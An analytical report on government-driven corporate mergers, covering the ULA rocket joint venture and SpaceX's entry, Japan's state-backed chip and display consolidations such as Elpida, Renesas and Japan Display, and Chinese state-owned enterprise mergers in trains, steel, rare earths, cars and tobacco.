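The government warned its defence suppliers in 1993 that there were too many of them, but in recent years it has tried to bring in more. In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril, a company founded in 2017, and General Atomics over Boeing, Lockheed and Northrop to develop its first drone fighters. In January 2026 the Department agreed to invest $1 billion in L3Harris's rocket motor business to increase production. L3Harris had bought Aerojet Rocketdyne after Lockheed's attempt failed, and it planned to list the rocket motor business on the stock exchange as a separate company.

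### United Launch Alliance

In May 2005 Boeing and Lockheed announced they would combine their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The two were bitter rivals, and Lockheed was suing Boeing for misconduct in an earlier competition for launches. But both had built new rockets, Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed's Atlas V, expecting many commercial customers who never came. In 2004, before the merger, federal auditors found that the military's rocket programme would cost $13.3 billion more than its original estimate of $18.8 billion, according to *Questioning Defense Merger Mania*, by the watchdog group POGO.

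FTC staff objected to the venture. Moiseyev (2006), an FTC official, wrote to the Pentagon that it would "unambiguously" create a monopoly. The companies claimed the venture would save about $150 million a year in infrastructure costs. The government was due to pay them nearly $550 million a year for those costs. Moiseyev doubted that a company without competitors would pass on much of the saving.

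The Pentagon agreed that the savings did not justify the loss of competition. In its reply to the FTC, the Department of Defense (2006) argued instead that the merger would make launches more reliable. National policy required "assured access to space", which meant keeping two types of rocket so that one could fly if the other failed. After a failure, a rocket had taken seven months on average to return to service, and sometimes as long as 23. But there were too few launches to give two separate workforces enough practice. A single workforce that built and launched both rockets could get more experience and make fewer mistakes.

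The Department supported this with records from two older rockets, which had failed less often when they flew more. Those records are suggestive, but customers also give more launches to a reliable rocket. The Department's other example was a faulty battery on a Delta IV. Lockheed had a suitable replacement, but the two companies took more than two months to settle the contract. A standing agreement to share parts could have prevented that delay without a merger.

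The plan's two rockets protected the military against a fault in either design, but because they came from one company, a mistake by engineers or managers who worked on both could ground them.

In October 2006 the FTC approved ULA by five votes to none. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006) set out the conditions. ULA had to treat all satellite makers equally and keep rivals' secrets from its owners, Boeing and Lockheed. When either owner sold the government a satellite together with its launch, it had to consider other companies' rockets fairly. The Secretary of Defense would appoint an official to enforce the conditions, which were not meant to restore competition between Boeing and Lockheed.

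SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded in 2002, asked the FTC to make ULA give up some or all of its subsidies. The FTC (2007) refused, saying its order was meant to prevent only harm that national security did not require. SpaceX had not yet put a rocket into orbit, and the FTC thought new competitors were unlikely to undo the damage from the merger. Kovacic, who voted for the deal, later revealed that the Pentagon and NASA had given the FTC spoken assurances that they would help newcomers compete, but neither put a specific commitment in writing.

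### SpaceX enters

ULA was as reliable as the Pentagon had hoped. By July 2020 it had made 140 launches without a failure, according to Kovacic. If each launch had a 2 per cent chance of failing, a run that long would happen about 6 per cent of the time, so ULA's true failure rate was probably below 2 per cent. This doesn't show that two separate companies would have done worse, because nobody knows how reliable they would have been with half as many launches each.

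The promised savings are harder to find. By the middle of the 2010s the Air Force was paying ULA more than $800 million a year to keep its factories and launch crews ready, on top of the price of each rocket. The 2006 subsidy was $550 million, but it covered less, so the difference is not simply a price rise. Still, ULA had little reason to cut its costs while the government covered them and had nobody else to buy from.

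NASA helped pay for the development of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, and in December 2008 it ordered 12 cargo flights to the space station for $1.6 billion. SpaceX had reached orbit for the first time only three months earlier, after three failures. NASA could take that risk because losing a load of food and equipment would cost far less than losing a $1 billion military satellite. The flights gave SpaceX the record of successful launches that the Pentagon required.

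The Air Force was slower to help. In 2013 it ordered 36 rocket cores from ULA without competition, and SpaceX sued the following year. They settled in January 2015, when the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition, and in May it certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 for military satellites. Congress had also become eager for an alternative after Russia seized Crimea, because ULA's Atlas V used Russian engines. In 2016 SpaceX won its first contract under the new arrangement, to launch a navigation satellite for $82.7 million. ULA had not bid, and the Air Force said the price was about 40 per cent less than it had been paying ULA for similar launches.

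Kovacic concludes that the FTC made a sound decision in 2006. He acknowledges that he is not a neutral judge, but he is persuasive about the importance of government purchasing. The FTC's conditions probably mattered less, because SpaceX entered mainly by selling launches directly to NASA and private satellite owners rather than through satellite contracts that Boeing or Lockheed controlled. NASA, a second government customer with its own budget and a greater tolerance for failure, did more to keep the market open than the FTC's rules on ULA's behaviour.

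Merging Boeing's and Lockheed's rocket businesses left the military with one supplier for almost nine years, so SpaceX's success does not show that the merger was harmless. The military had already agreed to cover both companies' fixed costs until 2011, so it could have kept the two businesses separate at least until the Falcon 9 began flying in 2010. But Boeing might then have left the rocket business, leaving the military dependent on the Atlas V and its Russian engines.

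Other industries also cannot count on a new competitor like SpaceX. Musk put $100 million of his own money into the company, and it found commercial customers who would buy launches regardless of the Pentagon's opinion of its rockets. A new submarine builder would have only one American customer. Most of SpaceX's later cost advantage came from landing and reusing its boosters, which the officials who approved ULA had no reason to expect.

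SpaceX, the newcomer, is now the largest supplier of military launches. In April 2025 the Space Force, which had taken over these launches from the Air Force, divided 54 planned missions among three companies. SpaceX received 28, worth about $5.9 billion, and ULA received 19, worth about $5.4 billion. Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, received seven. The awards average about $210 million a mission for SpaceX and $280 million for ULA, though the missions differ in difficulty.

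ULA had meanwhile replaced both of its old designs with a single new rocket, the Vulcan, so assured access now depended on having two companies. When the Vulcan was late, the Space Force moved navigation satellites to SpaceX's Falcon 9. In February 2026 one of the Vulcan's solid boosters malfunctioned, as another had in 2024. The Space Force paused military launches on the Vulcan while it investigated, but it could still use SpaceX.

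## Japanese memory chips and displays, 1999 to 2026

Japan's electronics groups mostly combined their chip and screen divisions because they no longer wanted to pay for them, whereas the American defence companies that merged in the 1990s wanted to stay in the weapons business. The Japanese mergers produced Elpida in memory chips, Renesas in the chips that control cars and appliances, and Japan Display in small screens. The state put money into all three. Elpida went bankrupt in 2012 and Japan Display lost money for more than a decade, but Renesas recovered.

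### Why the groups pooled their divisions

In the 1980s Japanese companies led the world in DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Samsung and other Korean makers overtook them in the 1990s. Each generation of chips needed a more expensive factory, and groups such as NEC and Hitachi also had many other businesses to fund.

When the steelmakers Yawata and Fuji merged in 1970, each brought a business it wanted to expand. A division that its parent wants to get rid of often comes with old factories, surplus workers and a parent unwilling to spend more on it. Merging such divisions can still suit the parents. Suppose three groups each have a division losing ¥30 billion a year. If they combine the divisions and a public fund takes 70 per cent of the new company, each parent keeps 10 per cent and its share of the annual loss falls from ¥30 billion to ¥9 billion, even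 if no factory has become more efficient.

MITI, which became METI in 2001, encouraged the mergers. A 1999 law let it approve companies' restructuring plans, making those companies eligible for state help. The state-owned Development Bank of Japan lent to companies and bought their shares. In July 2009 the government set up the Innovation Network Corporation of Japan (INCJ), a fund planned to last 15 years. The fund was meant to bring together technologies and businesses scattered across many companies, according to a paper published by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2009).

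### Elpida

NEC and Hitachi set up Elpida in December 1999 with strong backing from MITI, according to *Collapse of Elpida Tarnishes Hopes for Industrial Policy Revival*. They shared control equally, and their engineers disagreed about whose manufacturing methods to use. The two parents had together held about 17 per cent of the world DRAM market, but by 2002 Elpida held about 4 per cent. The 2001 crash in DRAM prices hurt every maker, so it does not explain why Elpida's share fell so far. That fall is the best evidence that the merger itself did harm, though the parents were also slow to pay for new equipment.

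Yukio Sakamoto, an outsider who had worked for Texas Instruments, became Elpida's president in late 2002. The company took over Mitsubishi Electric's DRAM business the next year and listed its shares in 2004, according to The Register (2012). *Elpida Bankruptcy Gives Korea DRAM Dominance* reports that by September 2011 Elpida had 12 per cent of the market, compared with Samsung's 45 and Hynix's 22.

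The financial crisis nearly put Elpida out of business. The price of a one-gigabit chip fell from $6 to under 60 cents by December 2008, according to The Shashi's *Elpida Memory*, and the company lost ¥178.9 billion on sales of ¥331 billion in the year to March 2009. In June 2009 the Development Bank agreed to buy ¥30 billion of its shares and lend it ¥10 billion, while private banks would lend ¥100 billion, as Negishi (2009) reported in *Japan's Elpida secures lifeline with $1.7 bln aid*. The government promised to cover 80 per cent of any loss on the shares. If the shares became worthless, taxpayers would lose ¥24 billion and the bank only ¥6 billion, so the bank had less reason to be careful. One METI official said Japan could not let Korea become the only source of DRAM.

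Under the rescue plan in the ministry's approval notice, Elpida would install advanced equipment for premium chips in Hiroshima and move most production of ordinary ones to Taiwan. But Inoue (2012) points out in *Elpida and the Failure of Japan Inc* that premium chips still made up only 30 per cent of sales in the 2010 financial year, so Hiroshima had to keep making ordinary ones. Phone makers wanted DRAM together with flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, and Elpida's rivals were better at supplying both. Inoue blames Sakamoto for this, and METI for backing a partnership with Taiwan Memory without understanding the situation in Taiwan. Elpida's rescue depended partly on another state-brokered merger, because Taiwan's government had planned Taiwan Memory as a way to consolidate its own struggling DRAM makers. That merger never happened because the companies would not join.

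Sakamoto later argued that the rescue was too small to give any large bank a reason to keep Elpida in business. Samsung planned to invest 11 trillion won (about $10 billion) in its chip business in 2010 alone, roughly six times the ¥140 billion that Elpida received from all its lenders and the state. But The Shashi observes that a larger rescue might only have prolonged the losses.

Elpida could not agree with METI and its lenders on how to refinance ¥92 billion due by April 2012, according to *Elpida files for bankruptcy protection after bailout fails*. It filed for bankruptcy in February 2012 with debts of ¥448 billion, which was then the largest failure of a Japanese manufacturer, according to Associated Press (2012). The American company Micron agreed to buy it for ¥200 billion and completed the purchase in July 2013. DRAM prices had recovered by then, and Micron valued the purchase in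 its accounts at about $1.5 billion more than it had paid. Micron still makes DRAM in Hiroshima, so Japan kept the factory and a supplier outside Korea, though under American ownership.

### Japan Display

In 2012 Sony, Toshiba and Hitachi combined their small-screen businesses into Japan Display. INCJ put in ¥200 billion for 70 per cent of the shares, and each parent kept 10 per cent. The company listed in March 2014, which let INCJ sell part of its stake before the annual losses began.

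Apple accounted for more than half of Japan Display's revenue for several years. Japan Display began building a factory to make liquid crystal displays (LCDs) for iPhones, and Apple advanced much of the roughly $1.5 billion cost. In autumn 2015, with the factory unfinished, Apple told Japan Display that it planned to move quickly to OLED screens, former company officials told Reuters in a report carried by Yeni Şafak. OLED pixels produce their own light, so they don't need the lamp that sits behind an LCD. Japan Display opened the factory anyway, stopped production there in 2019, and sold it to Sharp and Apple in 2020.

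Japan Display made OLED screens its main strategy only in August 2017 and began producing them only in October 2019, according to OLED-Info's *Ichigo Asset Management to invest up to $830 million in Japan Display*. By then Samsung had been making them for phones for about a decade. INCJ was partly to blame, because in 2015 it had put the OLED research of Sony and Panasonic into a separate company, JOLED, in which Japan Display had only a small stake. JOLED concentrated on larger screens and went bankrupt in 2023.

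INCJ kept putting money into Japan Display, including ¥75 billion in December 2016, when the company was heading for its third straight annual loss, according to Yole Group's *INCJ injects more capital to support Japan Display OLED ventures*. In 2019 INCJ was willing to let Chinese and Taiwanese investors take control, but the deal failed and a Japanese investment firm, Ichigo, invested instead. INCJ sold its last shares in March 2025. It had provided ¥462 billion and recovered ¥307.3 billion, according to *150 B. Yen Left Irrecoverable after Japan Fund's Aid for JDI*. Japan Display's sales had fallen from nearly ¥1 trillion in the year to March 2016 to ¥188 billion nine years later, two thirds of it from vehicle screens.

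### Renesas

Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric had combined most of their other chip businesses in 2003 as Renesas Technology. In April 2010 Renesas Technology merged with NEC Electronics to form Renesas Electronics. The new company made about 30 per cent of the world's microcontrollers, single-chip computers that control things like car engines and washing machines. When the earthquake of March 2011 damaged its main factory, carmakers around the world had to cut production.

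Renesas lost ¥115 billion, ¥62.6 billion and ¥167.6 billion in its first three financial years. It had inherited three companies' factories, and its main customers, Japanese manufacturers, were selling less. In July 2012 it announced that it would close or sell about half of its 18 Japanese factories.

The American investment firm KKR offered to rescue Renesas, but the government and the carmakers did not want a foreign owner. In December 2012 INCJ and eight customers, including Toyota and Nissan, agreed to invest ¥150 billion, of which INCJ would provide about ¥138.4 billion, according to The Japan Times (2012). They completed the investment in September 2013, which gave INCJ about 69 per cent of the company.

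INCJ paid ¥120 a share when the market price was ¥308, according to South China Morning Post's *Renesas to sell US$1.8b in shares to Japan fund, companies*. Renesas had about 417 million shares and issued 1.25 billion more. If the market had valued the old ones correctly, the average share after the issue was worth

*(417 × 308 + 1,250 × 120) ÷ 1,667 = ¥167*

That is almost 40 per cent more than INCJ paid. Part of INCJ's later profit therefore came at the expense of the old shareholders, mainly the three parent companies, rather than from the recovery.

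INCJ brought in Hisao Sakuta from the electronics company Omron to run Renesas. He continued the closures and put profit ahead of sales. The company gave up mobile phone chips and sold its display chip business. Sony bought a factory in Yamagata to make image sensors. Inoue had wanted METI to turn that factory into a contract chipmaker. Renesas cut its workforce from more than 40,000 in 2012 to about 20,000 in 2016, and made its first annual profit in the year to March 2015. It later bought several American and European chip companies, and INCJ sold its last shares in 2023. The Shashi notes that INCJ made a large return, helped by a weaker yen and a stronger market.

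### Why only Renesas recovered

| | Elpida | Japan Display | Renesas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was in charge | NEC and Hitachi equally, then an outside president from 2002 | INCJ as main shareholder, with frequent changes of president | Three parents, then INCJ and an outside chief executive from 2013 |
| Factories | Kept Hiroshima; the move to Taiwan slipped | Closed old ones but built a large new one for Apple | Closed or sold about half |
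| Customers | Many, who could easily switch | Apple, more than half of sales | Many, who could not easily switch |
| Pace of technology | A new generation every year or two | From LCD to OLED within a few years | Slow; some chips sell for over a decade |
| Plan attached to state money | Premium chips, with a Taiwanese partner | Better LCDs and OLEDs, with repeated new funding | Fewer factories and products |

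Clear authority helped Renesas, but Elpida had it too after 2002 and still failed. Renesas was also lucky to sell chips that its customers could not easily replace. A carmaker that designs an engine around one microcontroller has to repeat expensive tests before it can use another, so Renesas could lose money for three years without losing most of its customers. Elpida's customers could switch more easily, because a computer maker can buy its next batch of DRAM from Samsung.

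The Renesas merger allowed savings mainly through factory closures. But Elpida had few factories left to close by 2009, because it already made most of its chips in Hiroshima and at a joint factory in Taiwan. It could spread research costs over more chips than NEC or Hitachi could have alone, but Samsung was still almost four times its size.

Other DRAM makers failed too, which critics of the mergers have to explain. Qimonda, which the German company Infineon had spun off without merging it with a rival, went bankrupt in January 2009. Powerchip, Elpida's Taiwanese partner, lost so much money that it was delisted from the stock market in 2012. Hynix is a better comparison because it also came from a state-brokered merger. In 1999 the Korean government pressed LG to sell its chip business to Hyundai, and threatened to have banks cut off LG's credit if it refused. The merged company nearly collapsed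 in 2001, and Korean banks rescued it that year and again in 2002. Now called SK Hynix, it is one of the three big DRAM makers, alongside Samsung and Micron. Elpida might have survived with similar support, because DRAM prices recovered within about a year of its bankruptcy.

Elpida blamed falling prices, the strong yen and floods in Thailand that disrupted computer production, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Japanese Chipmaker Elpida Files for Bankruptcy* (2012). A chip that sold for $1 brought in about ¥120 in mid-2007 but only ¥77 in late 2011, so Elpida would have had to cut its costs in yen by more than a third to offset the change. The Korean won fell against the dollar over the same period, which helped Samsung and Hynix. But the exchange rate cannot be the whole explanation, since Qimonda and Powerchip did not pay their costs in yen.

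Sharp is a similarly useful comparison for Japan Display. INCJ tried to buy Sharp in 2016 but lost to the Taiwanese company Foxconn, according to Taipei Times (2016). Sharp recovered at first under Foxconn, then lost heavily on LCDs and began closing factories. It stopped production at Kameyama No. 2, one of its best-known factories, in October 2026. Renesas plans to buy the building for about ¥70 billion and make chips there, according to 聯合新聞網's *瑞薩傳擬砸700億日圓買夏普舊廠擴自有晶片產能*. Japan Display would probably have struggled under any owner, but building a large LCD factory for one customer made its losses much worse.

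### Rapidus and power chips

Japan has since tried to found a leading chipmaker instead of merging existing ones. Eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and NEC, set up Rapidus in August 2022 with only ¥7.3 billion of capital. In Hokkaido, it plans to use IBM's technology to make 2-nanometre chips, which are among the most advanced in the world. Akabane's *Japan’s Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry* (2026) puts Japan's own technology for making processors at 40 nanometres, many generations behind.

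Rapidus has no old factories to close and no rival engineering departments to reconcile, but it depends on the state far more than Elpida did. By June 2026 the government had provided ¥2.6 trillion, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). In October METI announced plans to buy another ¥400 billion of shares over three years, which would take the state's total investment in shares to ¥650 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 400 B. Yen More in Rapidus*.

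Rapidus expects to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, but it still needs customers. One potential customer, which already buys from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told Reuters that it could not go back to TSMC if Rapidus failed, according to Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026). The AI boom may help, because TSMC cannot supply everyone. The government has also paid for a TSMC factory in Kumamoto, with Sony and Denso as partners, which is less risky because it makes older types of chips.

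METI still encourages mergers in power chips, which control electric current in cars, trains and data centres. In 2023 it limited subsidies for power chip factories to projects of at least ¥200 billion, too much for most Japanese makers to spend alone. Rohm and Toshiba applied together and won up to ¥129 billion. In March 2026 they and Mitsubishi Electric agreed to discuss merging their power chip businesses. The three would have about 11 per cent of the world market, second to Infineon's 24 per cent, according to Omdia research figures reported by 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese news site.

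The talks sped up after Denso, a car parts maker in the Toyota group, offered to buy Rohm, according to Jiji Press' *パワー半導体統合、世界2位連合へ*. The Japanese magazine FACTA claims that METI had turned to Toyota because a foreign chipmaker was considering a bid for Rohm. No other source confirms this. Denso withdrew its offer in April.

*Mitsubishi Electric seeks September deal on power-chip merger with Toshiba, ROHM* (Wang, 2026) reported that Mitsubishi Electric wanted an agreement by September and that the companies were seeking government support. But Rohm and Toshiba wanted to include analogue chips, which process signals such as sound and temperature, while Mitsubishi Electric wanted only power chips. The three companies had not announced a final agreement by early December, according to Aktiencheck's *Rohm Aktie*. Power chips have many buyers and change more slowly than DRAM, so the merged company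 would resemble Renesas more than Elpida. It would also have three sets of factories, and Rohm already expects to save money by closing or combining some of them.

In 2024 the state bought JSR, a strong chip-materials company that did not need rescuing. JIC, the fund that succeeded INCJ, paid about ¥900 billion for JSR, a leading maker of the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits. JIC hoped to combine it with smaller Japanese suppliers, according to 오, in *日, 반도체소재 재편 다시 속도...JSR, 미쓰이화학에 매각 추진*. In November 2026 JIC agreed to sell JSR to Mitsui Chemicals for ¥1.84 trillion including debt. The Development Bank will provide ¥200 billion of that, according to Libnanews' *Mitsui Chemicals signs acquisition of JSR* (2026). Mitsui Chemicals will have to borrow most of the rest, and its shares fell about 8.5 per cent on the day of the announcement.

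## Chinese state-owned enterprises, 2003 to 2026

The Chinese government already owns most of the companies it merges, whereas Japan's public funds had to buy control of Renesas and JSR before they could reorganise them. Since 2003 the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) has held the central government's shares in its largest industrial groups, called central enterprises, which include oil companies, airlines, shipbuilders and carmakers. SASAC reports to the State Council, China's cabinet, and together they can order a merger without persuading a private owner to sell.

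SASAC started with 196 central enterprises. Mergers had cut the number to 102 by December 2016 (Zhejiang Online, 2016), and it was 96 in January 2020 (Zhang, 2020, *China's Central SOEs Beat 2019's Profit Growth Target Amid Mergers*). The number has since risen because the government also founds new groups. The latest, a chemicals group announced on 2 December 2026, became the 101st central enterprise (Lianhe Zaobao, *中国特种化工集团成立 央企数量增至101家*).

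Many of the largest mergers were part of a wave that began in 2015. Leutert's *Big is beautiful?* lists several official aims, including making Chinese firms more competitive abroad and cutting surplus capacity at home. It also notes that some Chinese analysts feared the mergers would reduce competition and create companies too complex to manage.

### How SASAC merges two companies

The State Council first approves the merger. In January 2026 SASAC announced that Sinopec, the oil refiner, would combine with China National Aviation Fuel, which supplies airports, according to Xinhua's *Sinopec, China National Aviation Fuel Group to conduct restructuring* (2026). Regulators in China and abroad had cleared the deal by 18 June, and the companies registered the change of ownership on 9 July, according to Global Times' *Sinopec completes reorganization with country’s dominant aviation fuel refiner*.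 The process took six months, whereas in Britain the talks between BAC and Hawker Siddeley had stalled over price.

SASAC can avoid that problem through free transfer, which moves shares from one state owner to another without payment. In 2019, for example, Anhui province gave the steelmaker Baowu 51 per cent of a local steel company, Magang. UDN's *8組17家單位集中簽約 大陸央企專業化整合加速推進* lists free transfer as one method, alongside asset swaps, share deals and alliances.

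Many central enterprises have listed subsidiaries with private shareholders. If two of these subsidiaries merge, their shareholders vote and exchange their shares at a fixed ratio. If only the parent company changes hands, the subsidiary's shareholders usually have no vote. The new parent does not have to offer to buy their shares, although a private buyer normally would have to after passing a 30 per cent stake.

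The Communist Party then decides who runs the merged group. Its Organization Department appoints the top executives of about fifty of the largest central enterprises, so a manager who resists a merger may also lose the chance of another senior post. In 2004 the Party rotated the heads of competing telephone companies among those companies.

Competition law has done little to constrain mergers between central enterprises. China has reviewed large mergers under its Anti-Monopoly Law since 2008 and blocked Coca-Cola's bid for a Chinese juice maker in 2009, but it has not publicly blocked a merger of central enterprises. The law exempts mergers between companies with the same controlling owner, and lawyers have disagreed about whether SASAC counts as a controlling owner. Review matters in cases like the Sinopec merger because other refiners that sell jet fuel may now depend on a Sinopec subsidiary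 to get it to airports.

### Trains

The trainmakers CSR and CNR were one company until the government split it in 2000. Caixin's *Chart of the Day* (2019) notes that the government also carved most of the large central enterprises out of monopolies that had carried out its economic plans.

CSR and CNR made nearly all of China's trains and undercut each other abroad. In January 2013, CSR bid about $1.27 million a carriage to supply electric trains to Argentina, while CNR and the other bidders asked for more than $2 million. They merged in June 2015 to form CRRC, and CNR's shareholders received 1.1 CSR shares for each CNR share. Viard, an economist, noted that managers of both companies reportedly opposed the merger even though the companies' share prices had risen. He suggested that control may have mattered more to the managers than profit.

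CRRC no longer had a Chinese competitor to undercut, but it continued to bid low against foreign ones. In 2016 it won an order from Chicago for 846 metro cars at about $1.3 billion, $226 million less than Bombardier's bid. A company trying to enter a new market has reason to bid low whether or not it has a rival at home.

Exports were also a small part of the business, as the European Commission noted in the Siemens-Alstom case. The merger therefore mattered most to China's railways, which could no longer make two suppliers compete for orders. The state railway operator buys most of the trains, so it may have been able to resist higher prices, as Carril and Duggan think the Pentagon did with merged weapons makers.

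### Steel

In 2016 the government planned to cut steel capacity by 100 to 150 million tonnes over five years. That December it merged Baosteel, in Shanghai, with Wuhan Iron and Steel to form Baowu. Wuhan's listed company had lost about 7.5 billion yuan (roughly $1.1 billion) the year before, while Baosteel's was still profitable. A merger lets one owner close the worst plants of either company, instead of each company waiting for the other to close plants first. Baowu then took over steelmakers from several provinces and became the world's largest.

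Brandt, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the steel mergers of 2018 to 2024 in *The Geography of Market Power*. Steel is expensive to transport, so a company can dominate one region even with a small share of the national market. They used data on regional sales to estimate how buyers weighed price, quality and distance, and data on individual plants to estimate costs. They then calculated the prices each group would charge under different owners.

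Mergers within regions, led by the most efficient companies, would have produced the best result. Costs would have fallen by 12.5 per cent and prices by 4 per cent, and the total gain to buyers and producers would have been 24 per cent. The actual mergers achieved less than a quarter of that, which implies a gain of under 6 per cent. Baowu's purchases accounted for about 60 per cent of this smaller gain. Prices did not fall after the actual mergers, and the margin between price and cost grew, so most of the benefit went to steelmakers.

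Brandt and his co-authors distinguish market power from efficiency by calculating prices and costs separately, but they do not observe the savings from each merger. They assume that a merged company pays less for iron ore and that its weaker plants can learn to match the lead company's efficiency. The first saving comes partly at the expense of mining companies. The second may take years, as it did at the British Aircraft Corporation, or never happen. If Baowu's plants learned less from each other than they do in the model, the mergers achieved even less.

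Private steelmakers were more efficient on average than state-owned rivals, but often could not buy them. Provincial governments also preferred mergers that kept production within their borders. That preference may sometimes have led to the kind of regional merger that did best in the model, but only if the province chose an efficient company to lead it. Nippon Steel's merger, by comparison, cut costs while barely raising prices.

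### Ships and rare earths

The government split China's state shipbuilder into two groups, CSSC and CSIC, in 1999 and reunited them in 2019. The two groups' main listed companies did not merge until September 2025, so for almost six years one parent controlled two listed shipbuilders with different private shareholders. The merged group's rising profits are weak evidence that the merger helped, because shipbuilding orders boomed worldwide during those years and Chinese yards also received subsidies.

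In December 2021 the government created China Rare Earth Group by combining the rare-earth businesses of two central enterprises, Chinalco and China Minmetals, with those of a company from the city of Ganzhou. Rare earths are metals used in, among other things, the magnets of electric motors and missiles. SASAC took 31.21 per cent of the new group directly, and the three former owners took 20.33 per cent each. By 2024 the government was dividing its national rare-earth mining quota between this group and one other.

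The government wanted this merger partly for market power. Small mines had ignored their quotas for years and sold cheaply, and the government wanted to control how much the industry produced and who received it. Evidence that prices rose because of the merger would count against it under Williamson's test, but Beijing might consider the higher prices a success.

Beijing did not need the merger to restrict exports, however, because it can require export licences from any number of companies. It introduced licences for several rare earths in 2025. American supplies in the first half of 2026 were still about 20 per cent below their 2022–2024 average despite a trade truce, according to 24 Kanal's *Менше залежності від імпорту* (2026), a Ukrainian report. Having fewer producers probably makes smuggling easier to prevent, but the fall in supplies is stronger evidence of the licences' effect than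 of the merger's.

### Dongfeng and Changan

The central government does not always get the merger it wants, even between companies it owns. In February 2025 the parents of two state carmakers, Dongfeng and Changan, said they planned to restructure with other centrally owned enterprises. Dongfeng's shares rose by as much as 86 per cent in a day before falling back to a gain of 19 per cent, according to Fortune's *Dongfeng jumps on bets consolidation will sweep China car market* (2025). The plan was to form a company provisionally called China Southern Auto Group, based in Chongqing, like Changan, but the government shelved it in June.

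The city governments of Chongqing and Wuhan, where Dongfeng is based, objected to the merger. They wanted to protect carmaking and related industries in their regions, according to TechNode's *China shelves restructuring plan to merge Changan and Dongfeng* (2025), which cites the business magazine Caixin. A city that lost a factory in the merger would also lose jobs and tax revenue.

Changan and Dongfeng also disagreed about the headquarters and who would make decisions, as Lee explains in *Changan Dongfeng merger crashes*. Accounts differ on who was meant to be in charge. Lee writes that Changan was to lead the restructuring, but according to an AI-generated summary published with Caixin's *Scrapped Merger Upends China's State Auto Overhaul* (2025), Dongfeng executives were to run the new group.

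On the day the merger plan collapsed, Changan's shares rose by 3.3 per cent and Dongfeng's fell by about 14 per cent. Investors may have expected that Changan would have to support a weaker partner after the merger. But Changan announced the same day that it would become part of a separate central enterprise, which could also explain its rise. China therefore ended up with one more central enterprise making cars.

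The industry still has too many factories. In September 2026 the average Chinese car factory ran at slightly over half of its capacity, according to The Business Times' *China’s crowded car industry moves towards consolidation*. That month the government's planning commission said it would support mergers of large car groups. Three days later the state carmaker GAC, which had lost 8.78 billion yuan in 2025, announced a plan for FAW, another state carmaker, to become its second-largest shareholder. City News Service's *GAC, FAW Deal Signals China Auto Shake-Up* reports that GAC's controlling owner would not change. This avoids the argument over control that contributed to the failure of the Dongfeng plan, but it also gives nobody clear authority to close factories in both groups.

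### When lower costs do not mean efficiency

The cigarette industry provides the clearest evidence of how a forced merger can look more efficient than it is. In May 2002 the tobacco regulator ordered state-owned factories making fewer than 100,000 cases a year to close, and encouraged those making fewer than 300,000 to merge with larger ones. The number of manufacturers fell from 340 in 1999 to 167 in 2006. Rubens (2023), in *Market Structure, Oligopsony Power, and Productivity*, studied the effects using data on 257 manufacturers, which accounted for 78 per cent of the revenue in the full industry survey.

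Farmers could in principle sell tobacco leaf only within their own county, so Rubens could compare places where the number of buyers had fallen with places where it had not. After 2002, leaf prices in the places that had lost buyers fell by half relative to the others, while factory workers' wages did not change significantly. The price factories received for cigarettes fell by 31 per cent.

Lower prices for both leaf and cigarettes do not by themselves show that larger factories were more efficient. Suppose a factory spends 60 yuan on leaf and 30 on everything else to make cigarettes that sell for 100. If it pays farmers half as much for the same leaf, its profit rises from 10 yuan to 40, though it makes no more cigarettes. A study that measures output per yuan of spending would record this as a large improvement in efficiency.

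Rubens therefore separated how productively factories used leaf from how little they paid for it. The median factory paid farmers about half of what an extra unit of leaf was worth to it. Consolidation widened that gap by 37 per cent on average compared with unaffected markets. The productivity of individual factories fell by about 5 per cent, which could be chance, but total productivity in the affected provinces fell by 42 per cent compared with other provinces. Rubens attributes most of that decline to factories using their power over farmers. A factory that buys less leaf to hold down the price may leave more of the crop to less efficient factories.

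Rubens estimates that consolidation accounted for 56 per cent of the growth in the income gap between tobacco farmers and cigarette workers from 2002 to 2006. These farmers found it hard to switch crops or move to a city. Suppliers in most other industries have more alternatives, so most mergers probably affect them less. But Rubens suggests that the same mistake may have inflated earlier estimates of productivity gains from consolidation elsewhere in China. Neither his study nor Brandt's measures innovation, one of the benefits officials promise most often.

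### One state as owner, lender and customer

A Chinese merger is hard to judge from the merged company's accounts because the state often owns both parties to the company's contracts, so its profit can rise without any gain to the state as a whole. Suppose a steelmaker owes state banks 100 billion yuan. If the banks cut its interest rate from 4 to 3 per cent, its profit rises by 1 billion yuan a year and theirs falls by the same amount. Similarly, if the state railway pays CRRC more for trains, CRRC's profit rises at the railway's expense.

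A company that buys a steel mill has to decide what the mill is worth, and outsiders can compare the price with later profits. Baowu got its stake in Magang through a free transfer, so there is no such evidence for that deal.

Official totals do not isolate the effect of mergers. SASAC's chairman said that central enterprises' profits from 2021 to 2025 were 56.2 per cent higher than in the previous five years, according to CGTN's *Senior official* (2026). That figure includes the profits of companies that never merged, and it also reflects price changes and new investment. Zhejiang Online reported that two shipping groups, ranked sixth and eighth in the world, became the largest by fleet capacity when they merged, but that ranking measures only their combined size.

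There is some evidence that companies choose acquisitions more carefully when they have less money. Wang Zhongchao, Yu Wenjing and Wang Fan (2024) found that after the state began requiring central enterprises to hand over part of their profits, the enterprises' listed subsidiaries made fewer acquisitions, and those they made performed better. Wang, Yu and Wang think one reason was less interference by officials. However, these acquisitions by subsidiaries may not resemble mergers ordered by the State Council.

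China has also tried combining only the part of an industry where duplication is most obvious. In 2014 its three mobile phone operators pooled their towers in a joint company, China Tower, but continued to compete for customers. Zhejiang Online reports that this saved 80.6 billion yuan of investment in just over two years. Sharing towers clearly saves some investment, but the figure depends on an official estimate of how many towers the operators would otherwise have built.

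### Artificial intelligence

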